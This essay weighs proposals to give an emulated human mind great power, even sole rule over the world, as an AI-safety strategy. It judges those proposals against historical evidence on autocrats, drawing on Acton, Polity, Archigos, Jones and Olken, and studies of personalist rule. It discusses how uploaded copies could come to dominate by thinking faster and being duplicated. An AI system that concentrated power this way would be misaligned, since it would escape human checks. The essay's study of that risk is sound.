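# What the record of rulers with near-unchecked power says about trusting one person, or one emulated mind

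## The question, and what counts as evidence

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to capture how its cells connect and behave, and software would then run the copy, which should think, remember and choose as that person would. An AI trained from scratch gets its goals from its training, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will want what people want. Some writers on AI safety see emulation as a way around this problem, because a copied human would start out with human values. The proposal is to copy a good person and give the copy great power.

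*First human upload as AI Nanny*, which proposes a copied human as a guardian over AI development, cites six earlier works on uploads or enhanced humans as a safer kind of AI, the oldest from 2011. According to the survey *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of them, Eth (2017), considered emulation the most likely route to safe advanced AI, especially if the brain belonged to a particularly moral person. More modest plans would only use copies as fast-thinking safety researchers. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a forum dialogue on one such plan, suggests that a copied human might plausibly come with a better guarantee of good behaviour than a language model.

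*Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes one of the more ambitious claims, that a faithful copy of a person would protect the original even if the copy became the sole ruler of the world. This gives the other eight billion people no particular reason to expect good treatment, since many kings took excellent care of themselves and neglected their subjects.

The modest plans may also lead to very powerful copies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons this could happen without anyone appointing them. They might think much faster than biological humans, and their owners might duplicate them like any other file.

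### Where brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The proposal needs an emulation in this sense, because a good imitation of a decent person's prose is no evidence that the imitator is decent.

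Scanning a brain destroys it. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, and software traces the neurons from one slice to the next. Complete wiring diagrams exist for a tiny worm (*C. elegans*) and for the adult fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Wiring alone does not determine how the cells behave, so modellers also need recordings of a living brain, and no team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Teams have run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified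 neurons.

Cost is part of the difficulty. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Better software has since brought the cost of correction down towards that of imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but a human brain is far larger than a mouse's.

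The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from an AI model, expects human-level AI to arrive first. Even with superhuman AI doing the research, it estimates that emulation would take six months at the very optimistic end and more likely over a year. It also notes that the best whole-animal model, of the worm, has fixed connections and cannot learn. To copy a person who goes on living and deciding, researchers would need the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, and slightly wrong rules might produce someone recognisably similar but with a different personality. The case for trusting an emulated mind depends on preserving personality, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of their report.

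### Why look at rulers

With no emulated person to observe, the argument rests on the claim that human values are good enough to trust with enormous power. *Uploading*, a forum essay, objects to the assumption that humans are automatically aligned with human values. A commenter under *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* objects on historical grounds that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever before. The reply there is that people would put a great deal of thought into a plan once uploading came near, and that the objection demands a rigour nobody asks for elsewhere. The reply may be right about the planning, but it doesn't address what the planners should believe about the person they pick, and history is almost the only evidence they have on that question.

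Rulers of states are the only people who have commanded armies, treasuries and police for years with nobody reliably able to stop them, and in large enough numbers to count. Laboratory studies can give a volunteer control over a stranger's payment for an hour. Company founders and generals have more power than that, but they answer to courts and governments.

The best-known sentence about rulers with near-unchecked power comes from a quarrel over how to write history. The historian Lord Acton wrote a critical review of Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. As First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts, Creighton printed the review but objected in private. Acton replied on 5 April 1887, in a letter that Acton and Creighton's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives in full. He was angry that Creighton had called the later medieval papacy tolerant when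 its popes had set up the Inquisition, and he rejected the idea that historians should give popes and kings the benefit of the doubt. He wrote that any presumption should be against those who hold power and should grow with their power, because historical judgement has to make up for the lack of legal judgement. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

Acton's remark began as a rule about the burden of proof. He backed it with cases, among them Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III ordering the destruction of a Scottish clan. He did not count the rulers who had behaved well or try to estimate a rate.

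In his next sentence, which is less well known but matters as much here, he wrote that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no authority. This describes a selection effect, in which rulers differ from other people because of how they came to power. The famous line describes a corruption effect, in which holding power makes rulers worse. An emulated person picked by a committee might avoid the selection effect entirely and still be vulnerable to the corruption effect.

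### What unchecked power means, and how to measure it

No ruler was ever wholly unchecked. Every ruler depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could stall or rebel. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the handbook to a long-running dataset on how states are governed, notes that even the absolute monarchies of old Europe left most social and economic life outside state control. Near-unchecked power therefore means power that no court, legislature, party or election can reliably block or end, and it is a matter of degree. "Autocrat" is a broader term for any ruler whom competitive elections do not hold to account. An autocracy can be personalist, with power held by one person or a very small circle, or institutionalized, with a party, army council or legislature that limits the ruler.

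Most researchers who count autocrats start from a Polity score. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the current version covers 167 countries from 1800 to 2018. Coders score each country out of ten for democracy and out of ten for autocracy, then subtract the autocracy score from the democracy score. The result falls between −10 and +10, with −10 to −6 as the suggested range for autocracies.

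The score is less useful for present purposes than it looks. Take four imaginary rulers, all of whom ban political opposition completely. The manual's weights give these autocracy points:

| | Hereditary king, no limits | Hereditary king, slight limits | Party-chosen leader, no limits | Coup leader, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the ruler gets the job | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Limits on the ruler | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
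| Ban on opposition | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Polity score | −10 | −8 | −9 | −7 |

The scale rates a king whom an assembly can sometimes block as more autocratic than a general who took power by force and whom no institution can block. This happens because it combines how rulers gain power with what they can do once they have it.

The manual's measure of executive constraints, which runs from 1 to 7, is the component that comes closest to measuring near-unchecked power. At 1 ("unlimited authority") the ruler governs by decree, ignores or rewrites the constitution, or dismisses the legislature at will. At 3 there are real but limited restraints, such as a legislature that blocks some decrees. At 5 a legislature or party council often changes or defeats the ruler's proposals, and at 7 such a body is the ruler's equal or superior. The even numbers are for cases in between. Courts, ruling parties,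 councils of nobles and armies can all count as restraints. A score of 1 or 2 is a fair working definition of near-unchecked power, with some caveats.

The measure applies to the chief executive, "whether individuals or collectivities", so a junta that answers to nobody scores 1 as a body, although each general in it may fear the others. The Polity IV Project once had a variable for how far the ruler depended on a cabinet, council or junta to keep the job, but dropped it. That variable was close to the difference between personalist rule and institutionalized autocracy. Coders also disagree. When the project recoded 148 countries for 1999 and compared the results with earlier codes, 131 came within two points on the overall scale, but executive constraints caused the most discrepancies, often of one point and sometimes of two. Differences of that size on a seven-point scale are enough to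 move a ruler in or out of the group.

The measure covers only regular limits on a ruler's power, so it does not count coups and assassinations as restraints. A ruler can score 1 and still fear being overthrown or killed.

To study those dangers and identify the rulers, researchers use Archigos, a list of the people who actually held power in each country, whatever their official titles. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes the list for 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page has a version that runs to the end of 2015. Rafael Trujillo was formally out of the Dominican presidency from August 1938 to May 1942, but he stays on the list because he ran the country throughout. A researcher working from lists of presidents would wrongly conclude that he had given up power.

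Archigos also records how each leader gained and lost power, and what happened to them in the following year. About three quarters of leaders suffered no punishment after leaving office. Among those whom domestic opponents removed by coup, revolt or other irregular means, only about a fifth escaped punishment, and 43% went into exile. Losing power was dangerous mainly for rulers whom opponents at home forced out, so a ruler who saw a coup coming had good reason to be afraid. An emulation that needed no army might not have that fear, or be restrained by it.

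### What using power well could mean

A benevolent autocrat is a ruler who could serve himself but uses unchecked power for the general good. Identifying one requires defining the general good, and the possible definitions conflict.

Economic growth is the easiest outcome to measure and the one economists have studied most, but it doesn't show how many people a ruler imprisoned. Lives lost or saved matter more, but counting them means estimating how many people would have died under a different ruler. A third outcome is how much freedom a ruler leaves people. Polity's coders collect nothing on civil liberties, but V-Dem (2018), the codebook of the Varieties of Democracy project, has one index for judicial limits on the executive and a separate one for equality before the law and individual liberty, so researchers can at least test whether unchecked rulers respected their subjects' freedoms.

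Willingness to give up power may be the most telling test for a proposal to hand power to one mind, but it is hard to score. The Archigos dataset counts voluntary retirement as a "regular" exit, along with term limits and lost elections. Identifying rulers who could have stayed but chose to leave therefore requires reading the individual cases.

If we average a ruler's record, ten good years can offset one massacre. Acton's correspondence with Creighton contains the opposite rule. Acton held that Calvin's part in the case of Servetus, a dissenter burned for heresy, outweighed all his writings, and the notes accompanying the letter base the final judgment on the worst action. This rule seems harsh for assessing a whole life, but it makes more sense for deciding whom to trust with power that nobody can take back, because the worst act may have the most lasting effects.

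### From the record to a verdict

Anyone who uses the record of rulers to judge one emulated person has to decide which rulers to count, choose an outcome, estimate how much of that outcome the ruler caused, and judge how much of the pattern would carry over to an emulation. An error in any of these steps is enough to spoil the conclusion.

The reference class is the set of past rulers treated as comparable to the new case. Choosing them from memory works badly because people remember monsters and founding fathers. A dataset is better, but it still depends on how it defines a leader. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a newer list going back to 1789, loosely defines a leader as someone at or near the apex of power, which can include people whom Archigos leaves out. The median leader in Archigos lasted 729 days, and the mean was about twice that because a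 few stay for decades. Five percent were gone within three weeks. Counting each ruler once gives a three-week president the same weight as a thirty-year dictator, while counting years lets the long-ruling dictators dominate. Both methods are valid, but what is true of most rulers may not be true of most years under rulers.

The danger in choosing an outcome is measuring what is available and then treating it as what matters. Evidence that unchecked rulers are no worse for growth than elected ones would be interesting, but it would not show whether they are more likely to commit mass killing.

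The leader effect is the part of a country's results that comes from who rules it, apart from luck, region and institutions. It is hard to isolate because a ruler may inherit a boom or a civil war. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. The cause could be the leaders' own violence, but it could as easily be that some countries are prone to coups whoever is in charge. Economists have tried to separate the ruler's effect from the country's by comparing growth before and after a ruler died in office. Historians have no comparable method for atrocities, so they have to argue case by case about who gave the order and whether anyone else would have given it.

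No dataset can settle the last judgment, about what transfers. Suppose the record turned out to be dreadful and the rulers themselves were to blame. If the cause was the ambition and ruthlessness that got them to the top, the record would be weak evidence about a kind schoolteacher whom others chose for scanning. If the cause was years of flattery, fear and impunity, there would be reason to worry about the schoolteacher's copy too, especially if no one could remove it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* raises a similar worry, that an emulated brain may be less moral than the person it came from because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. The average ruler's conduct reflects both selection and corruption, and an emulation might inherit only part of that combined effect.

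## How much one ruler changes a country

The record of rulers can teach something about trusting one person only if it matters who is in charge. Thomas Carlyle saw history as the work of a few great individuals, while Tolstoy thought famous leaders were only names that people attach to events that would have happened anyway. The sociologist Max Weber thought an individual can matter a great deal where neither bureaucracy nor settled custom stands in the way. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested these views on economic growth. They chose growth partly because it is hard for a ruler to affect. A ruler can change many laws without changing how fast the economy grows.

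### Why comparing growth under different rulers misleads

Comparing average growth under each ruler does not show how much rulers affect growth, because growth also affects who rules. American presidents win re-election more often in a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high.

Suppose that growth depended on luck and not on rulers, but that a run of bad years still tended to bring a ruler down. The next ruler would usually see better years, because bad luck seldom lasts, and so would have a higher average than a predecessor who had done nothing wrong. A researcher who took these averages at face value would wrongly conclude that leaders have a large effect on growth.

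Jones and Olken got around this by studying rulers who lost power for reasons unconnected with the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they identified 105 who died in office, excluding deaths in coups. They dropped the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. Of the other 77, 65 died of natural causes and 12 in accidents. They also excluded 15 for lack of growth data and five who died too soon after another leader to separate the effects of the two deaths, which left 57.

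For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They left out the year of the death, when the succession might briefly disrupt the economy, and adjusted for the country's usual growth and for worldwide changes in growth.

The method depends on the timing of the deaths being unrelated to the economy, and it seems to have been. Growth in the preceding years did not predict when a leader would die. The 57 leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise similar. When Jones and Olken moved each death five or six years earlier in their analysis, they found nothing unusual at the false dates. Leaving out heart attacks and air crashes, the deaths that attract most conspiracy theories, made little difference.

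Some of the 57 cases look dramatic. China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets, elections and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year.

Other cases are harder to interpret. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2003), an early draft of the same study, discusses Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, who died in 1993 after 14 consecutive years of economic decline. His government had borrowed heavily to build a new capital in his home town, along with the world's largest Catholic basilica. But the prices of cocoa and coffee, the country's main exports, had also collapsed, and a currency devaluation soon after his death would have helped any successor. In Taiwan,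 Chiang Kai-shek's son took over in 1975 and growth continued as before. Anyone can argue for or against the importance of rulers by choosing among these examples, so answering the question requires a single statistic for all 57.

### Working out the size of the effect

Growth varies from year to year even under the same ruler. In these countries, the standard deviation of yearly growth (roughly its typical distance from the average) was about 6 percentage points. The calculation uses squared standard deviations because they add up when the sources of variation are independent.

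1. Noise of 6 points a year has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 36. Averaging over five years cuts it to 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2.
2. The change across a death is the difference between two such averages, so the variances add to 14.4. The square root is 3.8. Growth would typically shift by 3.8 points across a death even if no ruler ever mattered.
3. The J statistic divides each actual squared change by the squared change that noise alone would produce in that country, and averages the result over all the deaths. If rulers don't matter, J should be about 1.
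4. For the 57 deaths J was 1.312, so the squared changes were 31% larger than noise explains. The excess is 14.4 × 0.312, or about 4.5.
5. The dead ruler and the successor both contribute to the excess. Each accounts for half, about 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5.

A ruler one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five rulers in six, therefore adds about 1.5 points of growth a year. Jones and Olken report 1.47, the small difference being due to rounding. Written as a formula, the calculation is

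θ² = (J − 1) × σ² ÷ (T × (1 − ρ))

where θ is the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality, σ is the yearly noise, T is the number of years in each window and ρ is the correlation between a ruler's quality and the successor's.

The estimate of 1.5 points is based on a ρ of zero, meaning no correlation between one ruler and the next, as if each country drew its next ruler at random. If successors resemble the rulers they replace, as in Taiwan, the change after a ruler's death understates how much rulers in general differ. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the estimate to about 2.1 points. If every good ruler were followed by an equally bad one, the estimate would fall to about 1 point.

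"Leader quality" here means whatever traits of a ruler raise or lower growth, which could include good judgement or skill at picking finance ministers. A ruler can rank high on it without being decent.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If rulers made no difference, chance would still produce a J this high about 6% of the time. A separate test ranks the change at each death against changes at other dates in the same country. In that test the probability is about 2%, but it rises to 17% if the second window starts two years later. Both tests gave stronger results when Jones and Olken left out leaders who had been in office for less than two years.

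An effect of 1.5 points raises the typical shift across a ruler's death only from 3.8 points to about 4.3, so nobody could tell from one country's figures whether its ruler made the difference.

### Rulers with fewer limits

Weber's view implies that rulers should matter more where they face fewer constraints. Jones and Olken divided the leaders by their country's Polity score in the year before the death. They counted a score of 0 or below as autocracy, a looser cutoff than the −6 Polity's handbook suggests. By that definition, 29 of the dead leaders were autocrats and 22 were democrats, and the rest had no score.

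For the autocrats, J was 1.621. The same arithmetic gives an excess of 14.4 × 0.621, or 8.9. Half of that is about 4.5, whose square root is 2.1. An autocrat one standard deviation better than average therefore added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. Five-year windows can't establish whether an effect of that size lasts, but if it lasted twenty years, the country would be about 50% richer than under an average autocrat.

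For the democratic leaders, J was 1.000, the value expected from noise alone. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because with only 22 leaders, chance would typically move J by about 0.3 in either direction. The test could easily miss a modest effect.

Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found much stronger effects where there were no political parties, and also where there was no legislature. In the nine cases without parties, changes as unusual as those observed would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. In the 15 cases with parties, there was no detectable effect. Rulers without parties or a legislature are the closest in the study to having near-unchecked power, but nine cases is a very small sample.

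A comparison of 13 autocrats who had seized power with 13 who had not gave different results depending on the test. One test showed a substantial effect only among those who had seized power, while the ranking test showed little difference between the groups. No effect was detectable in the poorest countries, perhaps because a ruler can change little when the state barely functions.

Other studies disagree about whether autocrats matter more than democratic leaders. Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021) used a different test and found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. *Leader Value Added*, which estimates the contribution of individual rulers, found that leaders outside democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect.

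Jones and Olken also looked for the policies behind the changes. Inflation shifted after autocrats died but not after democrats did. They found no strong evidence that government spending or trade changed, and no unusual change in armed conflict. Wars are rare enough that 57 deaths might not reveal an effect even if there was one, so the study is little help in judging how much an individual ruler affects whether people live or die.

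An autocrat's death can also change the system of government, and the 2.1 points include the effects of such changes. In their 2003 draft, Jones and Olken found that democracy scores rose by about a tenth of the scale after autocrats died, although the rise was statistically weak. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) describes stronger evidence from assassination attempts. Jones and Olken compared leaders killed in an attack with leaders who survived one, assuming that luck decided who survived. Countries moved to democracy at three times the usual rate after an autocrat was killed, while killing a democrat had no such effect. An autocrat may therefore affect growth partly by keeping a political system in place, which is an effect of the ruler that doesn't depend on his skill at running an economy.

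### A wide spread does not mean a bad average

J squares every change, so a boom after a ruler's death raises it as much as an equally large slump does. A high J for autocrats means that they differ a great deal from one another, but it doesn't show whether they are good or bad for growth.

The rises and falls in growth nearly cancelled out, with an average fall of 0.1 points a year over all 57 deaths. Growth rose by 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democratic leaders died, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

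Jones and Olken made a stronger claim in their 2003 draft. They wrote that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies, and put the rise at 3% for highly autocratic leaders. But a simple comparison showed a rise of only about one percentage point, which chance could explain. The larger figure appeared only after they adjusted for how autocratic the regime was and for the leader's age and years in office. Growth fell in 28 of the 57 cases.

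The draft also reported that ten of the 12 countries that took small steps towards democracy grew faster afterwards, while all five that took large steps grew more slowly. Neither claim is in the 2005 version, and someone who reads the draft first could come away with a much simpler story about dictators than the published one. Three years later Jones still described it as an open question whether leaders are good for growth, bad for it or both.

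Even a precise estimate of the average change would not settle whether autocrats are harmful, because each comparison is between a ruler who died and his successor, and so misses any harm that all autocrats do equally. If every autocrat reduced his country's annual growth by three percentage points, growth would stay the same when one died and another took over. J would be 1 and the average change would be zero.

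The more outcomes vary between autocrats, the more depends on choosing the right person to emulate. The average outcome is roughly what to expect if the method of choosing is no better than the way countries ended up with their autocrats. Estimating that average requires comparing kinds of government.

### The average under different kinds of government

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, which Democracy Digest's *Democracy fosters economic growth (but democratization is no walk in the park)* gives as 25 years. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gain to more investment, more schooling and better health. The size of the gain is disputed. Eberhardt, in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that dropping a small number of observations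 could change the results. Using a method that lets the effect differ between countries, he found a positive effect about half as large.

These studies group all autocracies together, although a country run by a disciplined party has little in common with one run by a single man and his relatives. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a working paper revised in January 2026, distinguishes the two kinds. Its examples of institutionalized autocracy are Mexico under its long-ruling party and Singapore under the People's Action Party, and its examples of personalist rule are Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

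In the raw figures, which cover 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, democracies grew by 2.4% a year on average, institutionalized autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. An extra point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be, though a gap of that size is small compared with the ordinary swings in growth. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

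Raw averages have the same kind of problem as the comparison of reigns. Poor growth may lead to dictatorship as well as follow from it, and a country may be both badly governed and landlocked. Blattman and colleagues therefore used a panel model, which follows many countries over many years and extends the one that Acemoglu and colleagues had used. It explains the logarithm of a country's income per person in a given year by adding up:

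- a fixed amount for the country, so that the comparison is between the same country at different times;
- a fixed amount for the year, which absorbs worldwide booms and slumps;
- the country's income in each of the previous four years, because changes of regime often come during a downturn;
- an amount that applies if the country is an autocracy of any kind;
- a further amount that applies if the autocracy is personalist.

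The amount for autocracy measures the gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and the further amount measures what personalist rule adds to or subtracts from that gap. Their sum is the gap between personalist autocracies and democracies. Each amount is the difference in the first year after a change of regime, but a small first-year difference can grow much larger because each year's income depends on the previous year's.

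Before dividing autocracies into types, Blattman and colleagues estimated the penalty for autocracy in general, using eight different codings of which countries count. Five showed a statistically significant penalty of between 0.5% and 0.8% of income in the first year. The other three, including the ones that use Polity and V-Dem scores, did not. The results differ partly because the Polity coding and one of the others leave out a number of countries and years, and partly because the codings draw the line between democracy and autocracy in different places. If regimes that mix elections with authoritarian control count as democracies, the penalty shrinks and loses statistical significance.

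They then added personalist rule, using six measures in seven combinations. The numbers below are percentage differences in income per person in the first year, and an asterisk marks those that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Measure of personalist rule | Institutionalized autocracy against democracy | Personalist against institutionalized autocracy | Personalist autocracy against democracy |
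|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from army and party | +0.03 | −0.99* | −0.96* |
| The same measure with another list of autocracies | −0.05 | −1.10* | −1.15* |
| Regime type classified as personalist | +0.39 | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Ruler's ties to security forces and party | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Polity's limits on the executive | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| V-Dem's legal limits on the executive | −0.20 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
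| Branches of government able to veto policy | −0.04 | −0.86* | −0.90* |

Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy carries a growth penalty should also believe that the penalty falls on personalist regimes. The table supports that conditional claim, but gives much less support to the simpler claim that personalist rule is bad for growth. Only three of the seven combinations show that, and two of those use the same measure.

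The Polity row complicates the question of near-unchecked power, because it shows no loss of growth under executives with unlimited authority. It differs from the first row because the measures pick out different regimes, not because Polity is missing some countries. When Blattman and colleagues applied the first row's measure to the countries that Polity covers, personalist autocracies still did about 1% worse than institutionalized ones. Across autocracies, the correlations between the measures are mostly around 0.2, and some classify Mao's China as personalist while others do not.

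One possible reason is that Polity's lowest score covers unchecked juntas as well as lone dictators. If so, the harm would come from concentrating power in one person rather than from the lack of outside checks. The last row of the table complicates this, since it counts checks and still shows a penalty. It also sets a very low bar for personalist rule, which about three quarters of all autocratic years meet.

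### How far the causal claim goes

Blattman and colleagues advise caution about causal claims from this kind of regression. Theirs assumes sequential exogeneity, which means that after accounting for the country, the year and recent income, whatever else raises or lowers income is unrelated to the kind of regime the country has or has had. A threatened civil war would break this assumption if it led a ruler to concentrate power one year and wrecked the economy the next. The estimated effect of concentrating power would then include economic damage caused by the threat of war.

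The comparison also relies on the few countries that changed regime type. In the coding behind the first row of the table, institutionalized autocracies became personalist 43 times, and the reverse happened 34 times. Democracies became institutionalized autocracies only six times, and the reverse happened 20 times. The finding that institutionalized autocracies do as well as democracies therefore has a wide margin of error. The estimate in the first row is +0.03%, but the data would also fit a penalty of 0.6%, about what the same coding gives for autocracy as a whole.

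Dictators might inflate their growth figures, but a comparison with night-time lights seen from space gave no consistent sign that personalist regimes misreport differently from other regimes. The main results were similar when Blattman and colleagues left out planned economies, removed one country at a time or allowed for new regimes often bringing new leaders. They did not correct for a known problem with comparing countries that change regime at different times, because statisticians have not yet solved it for two overlapping kinds of change. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

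### Why personal rule might cost growth

The evidence on causes is even more tentative, because the results depend on how personalist rule is measured. When Blattman and colleagues measured it by the ruler's hold on offices, it was associated with lower private investment but not lower public investment. Productivity was lower than in institutionalized autocracies, though about the same as in democracies. Riots were about nine percentage points more likely in a given year, against an average of 25%. When they measured it by the number of branches able to veto policy, it was associated with fewer children in school, higher child mortality, less tax revenue and more civil war.

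Neither measure showed a consistent difference in inflation crises, openness to trade or market reform. This is compatible with the shifts in inflation that Jones and Olken found after autocrats died, because some autocrats may run much higher inflation than others even if autocrats as a group do no worse than elected governments.

Several of the explanations that Blattman and colleagues take from earlier theory could apply even to a well-meaning ruler. Investors hold back where no legislature or party could stop the ruler from seizing what they build, and they cannot easily verify his good intentions, which he could easily abandon. Officials who fear punishment withhold bad news, so the ruler makes decisions on poor information. A ruler worried about rivals promotes loyal people over competent ones. Other explanations depend on motive. For example, a ruler with a narrow circle of supporters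 tends to pay them off instead of building schools. A kind person with the same powers would have less reason to do that, but might still frighten investors and hear too little bad news.

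## Counting the rulers who were good and bad for growth

A comparison of regimes gives an average, but someone choosing one person to copy would also want to know how often individual rulers turned out well or badly. Two pairs of economists have tried to count them, and both found that few rulers were clearly good for growth. They disagree about whether clearly bad autocrats are more common, largely because they used different benchmarks.

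### Counting against luck

*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) combined the Archigos list of leaders with Polity scores and historical income estimates for 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It counted anyone governing with a Polity score below 6 as an autocrat, which includes every government short of full democracy. Based on each leader's average score, the sample has 617 autocrats and 651 democrats. Income per person grew by 1.1% a year under the autocrats and 2.0% under the democrats. When all the leaders were ranked by growth, 27% of the autocrats were in the slowest fifth, compared with 14% of the democrats. The gap was much smaller in the fastest fifth, which included 18% of the autocrats and 21% of the democrats.

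For the count itself, they treated each year's growth as

growth = baseline + this autocrat's effect + noise

The model has a separate term for each autocrat, so the baseline is in effect average growth in democratic years. A ruler is growth-positive if growth in his years beat the baseline by a margin that luck alone would produce only 2.5% of the time, and growth-negative if it fell short by an equally unlikely margin. Even if no autocrat had any effect, 2.5% of them should pass each test by luck, so that share is the benchmark.

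The regressions use each year's score and cover 661 autocrats. About 22 (3.3%) were growth-positive, compared with the 16 or 17 expected by chance. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). About 45 (6.8%) were growth-negative, nearly three times the number expected by chance.

The method attributes all growth during a ruler's time in power to him. Rizio and Skali call this charitable to autocrats, but it also attributes the damage from every drought and price collapse to them.

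They repeated the count 68 times with changes such as dropping short reigns, moving the line between autocracy and democracy, allowing nine years for policies to take effect and adjusting for world commodity prices. Growth-positive autocrats were not more common than chance in any version at the usual 5% threshold, while growth-negative ones were in nearly all. Autocrats were especially bad at avoiding slumps. Nearly 15% presided over significantly more years in which income fell by 2% or more, and none presided over significantly fewer.

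One of these variations separates rulers by how autocratic their governments were. Among the 277 rulers of full autocracies, with Polity scores of −6 or lower, 4.7% were growth-positive and 5.8% growth-negative, so the imbalance nearly disappears. It was largest in the mildest category, with scores from 1 to 5, where 4.0% were growth-positive and 9.9% growth-negative. The baseline differs between categories, because Rizio and Skali compared each one with all the more democratic ones. Even so, much of the large excess of bad rulers in the headline result comes from half-democratic governments, whose leaders had the least power of anyone in the count.

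### Did the good ones inherit their growth?

A growth-positive ruler may have raised growth or may have taken over during a boom. To check, Rizio and Skali took the 23 autocrats who were growth-positive after an adjustment for worldwide booms and slumps. They subtracted each country's usual growth and each year's worldwide growth, then fitted one trend to the years before the ruler took power and another to the years after, using windows of five and ten years. If the ruler raised growth, it should jump at the date of entry, and if he inherited a boom, the two trends should roughly meet.

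None of the twelve estimates for growth-positive autocrats was statistically significant. Under growth-negative autocrats, growth dropped by 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and all but one of the estimates were significant. Rizio and Skali conclude that the good autocrats were largely "riding the wave" of earlier success, while the bad ones actually damaged growth.

The evidence that the good autocrats inherited their growth is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Their estimated jumps were all upward, by 2.8 to 6.1 points, which is more than the 2.1 points a year that Jones and Olken attribute to an unusually good autocrat. The jumps weren't statistically significant because the standard errors were between 2.9 and 4.8 points. With a standard error of three points, a real three-point jump would reach significance only about one time in six. Rizio and Skali calculated that their test had a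 better than 96% chance of detecting an effect, which is hard to reconcile with errors that large. The results are compatible with these rulers either inheriting a boom or starting one.

There is also a problem with the bad autocrats, because Rizio and Skali picked them on the basis of unusually low growth during their rule. Some will simply have had bad luck in those years, so a drop in growth when they took power is partly a result of how the group was chosen. Some may also have taken power during a crisis that would have wrecked the economy under anyone.

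### Why average growth says little about a ruler

In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) compared three explanations for why growth swings more in autocracies than in democracies. If individual rulers were responsible, growth should differ mainly between rulers, and if stable autocratic systems were responsible, it should differ mainly between countries. Instead, growth varied far more from year to year under the same ruler, especially in autocracies, and fast growth under an autocrat tended to fade. Easterly thought the third explanation, that democracies absorb outside shocks better, fitted best. But poverty, war and dependence on commodity exports tend to go with autocracy and predict erratic growth about as well as autocracy does, and he did not claim to have run a rigorous test.

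If most of the variation is within terms, a short reign's average growth is mostly luck. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) adjusts for this by applying a method from research on schoolteachers to national leaders. A class with high test scores may have had a good teacher or may just have been a good class, so researchers give the teacher only part of the credit, and a larger part as they observe more classes. Pulling a noisy estimate towards the average is called shrinkage. Easterly and Pennings developed the method further in *Leader Value Added*.

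In simplified form, the calculation is

estimated effect = weight × (growth under the ruler − growth expected without him)

weight = L² ÷ (L² + N² ÷ T)

where L is the typical size of leaders' true effects, N is the yearly noise in growth and T is the number of years in office. The growth expected without him comes from the same region in the same years, with a partial adjustment for how the country grew under its other rulers.

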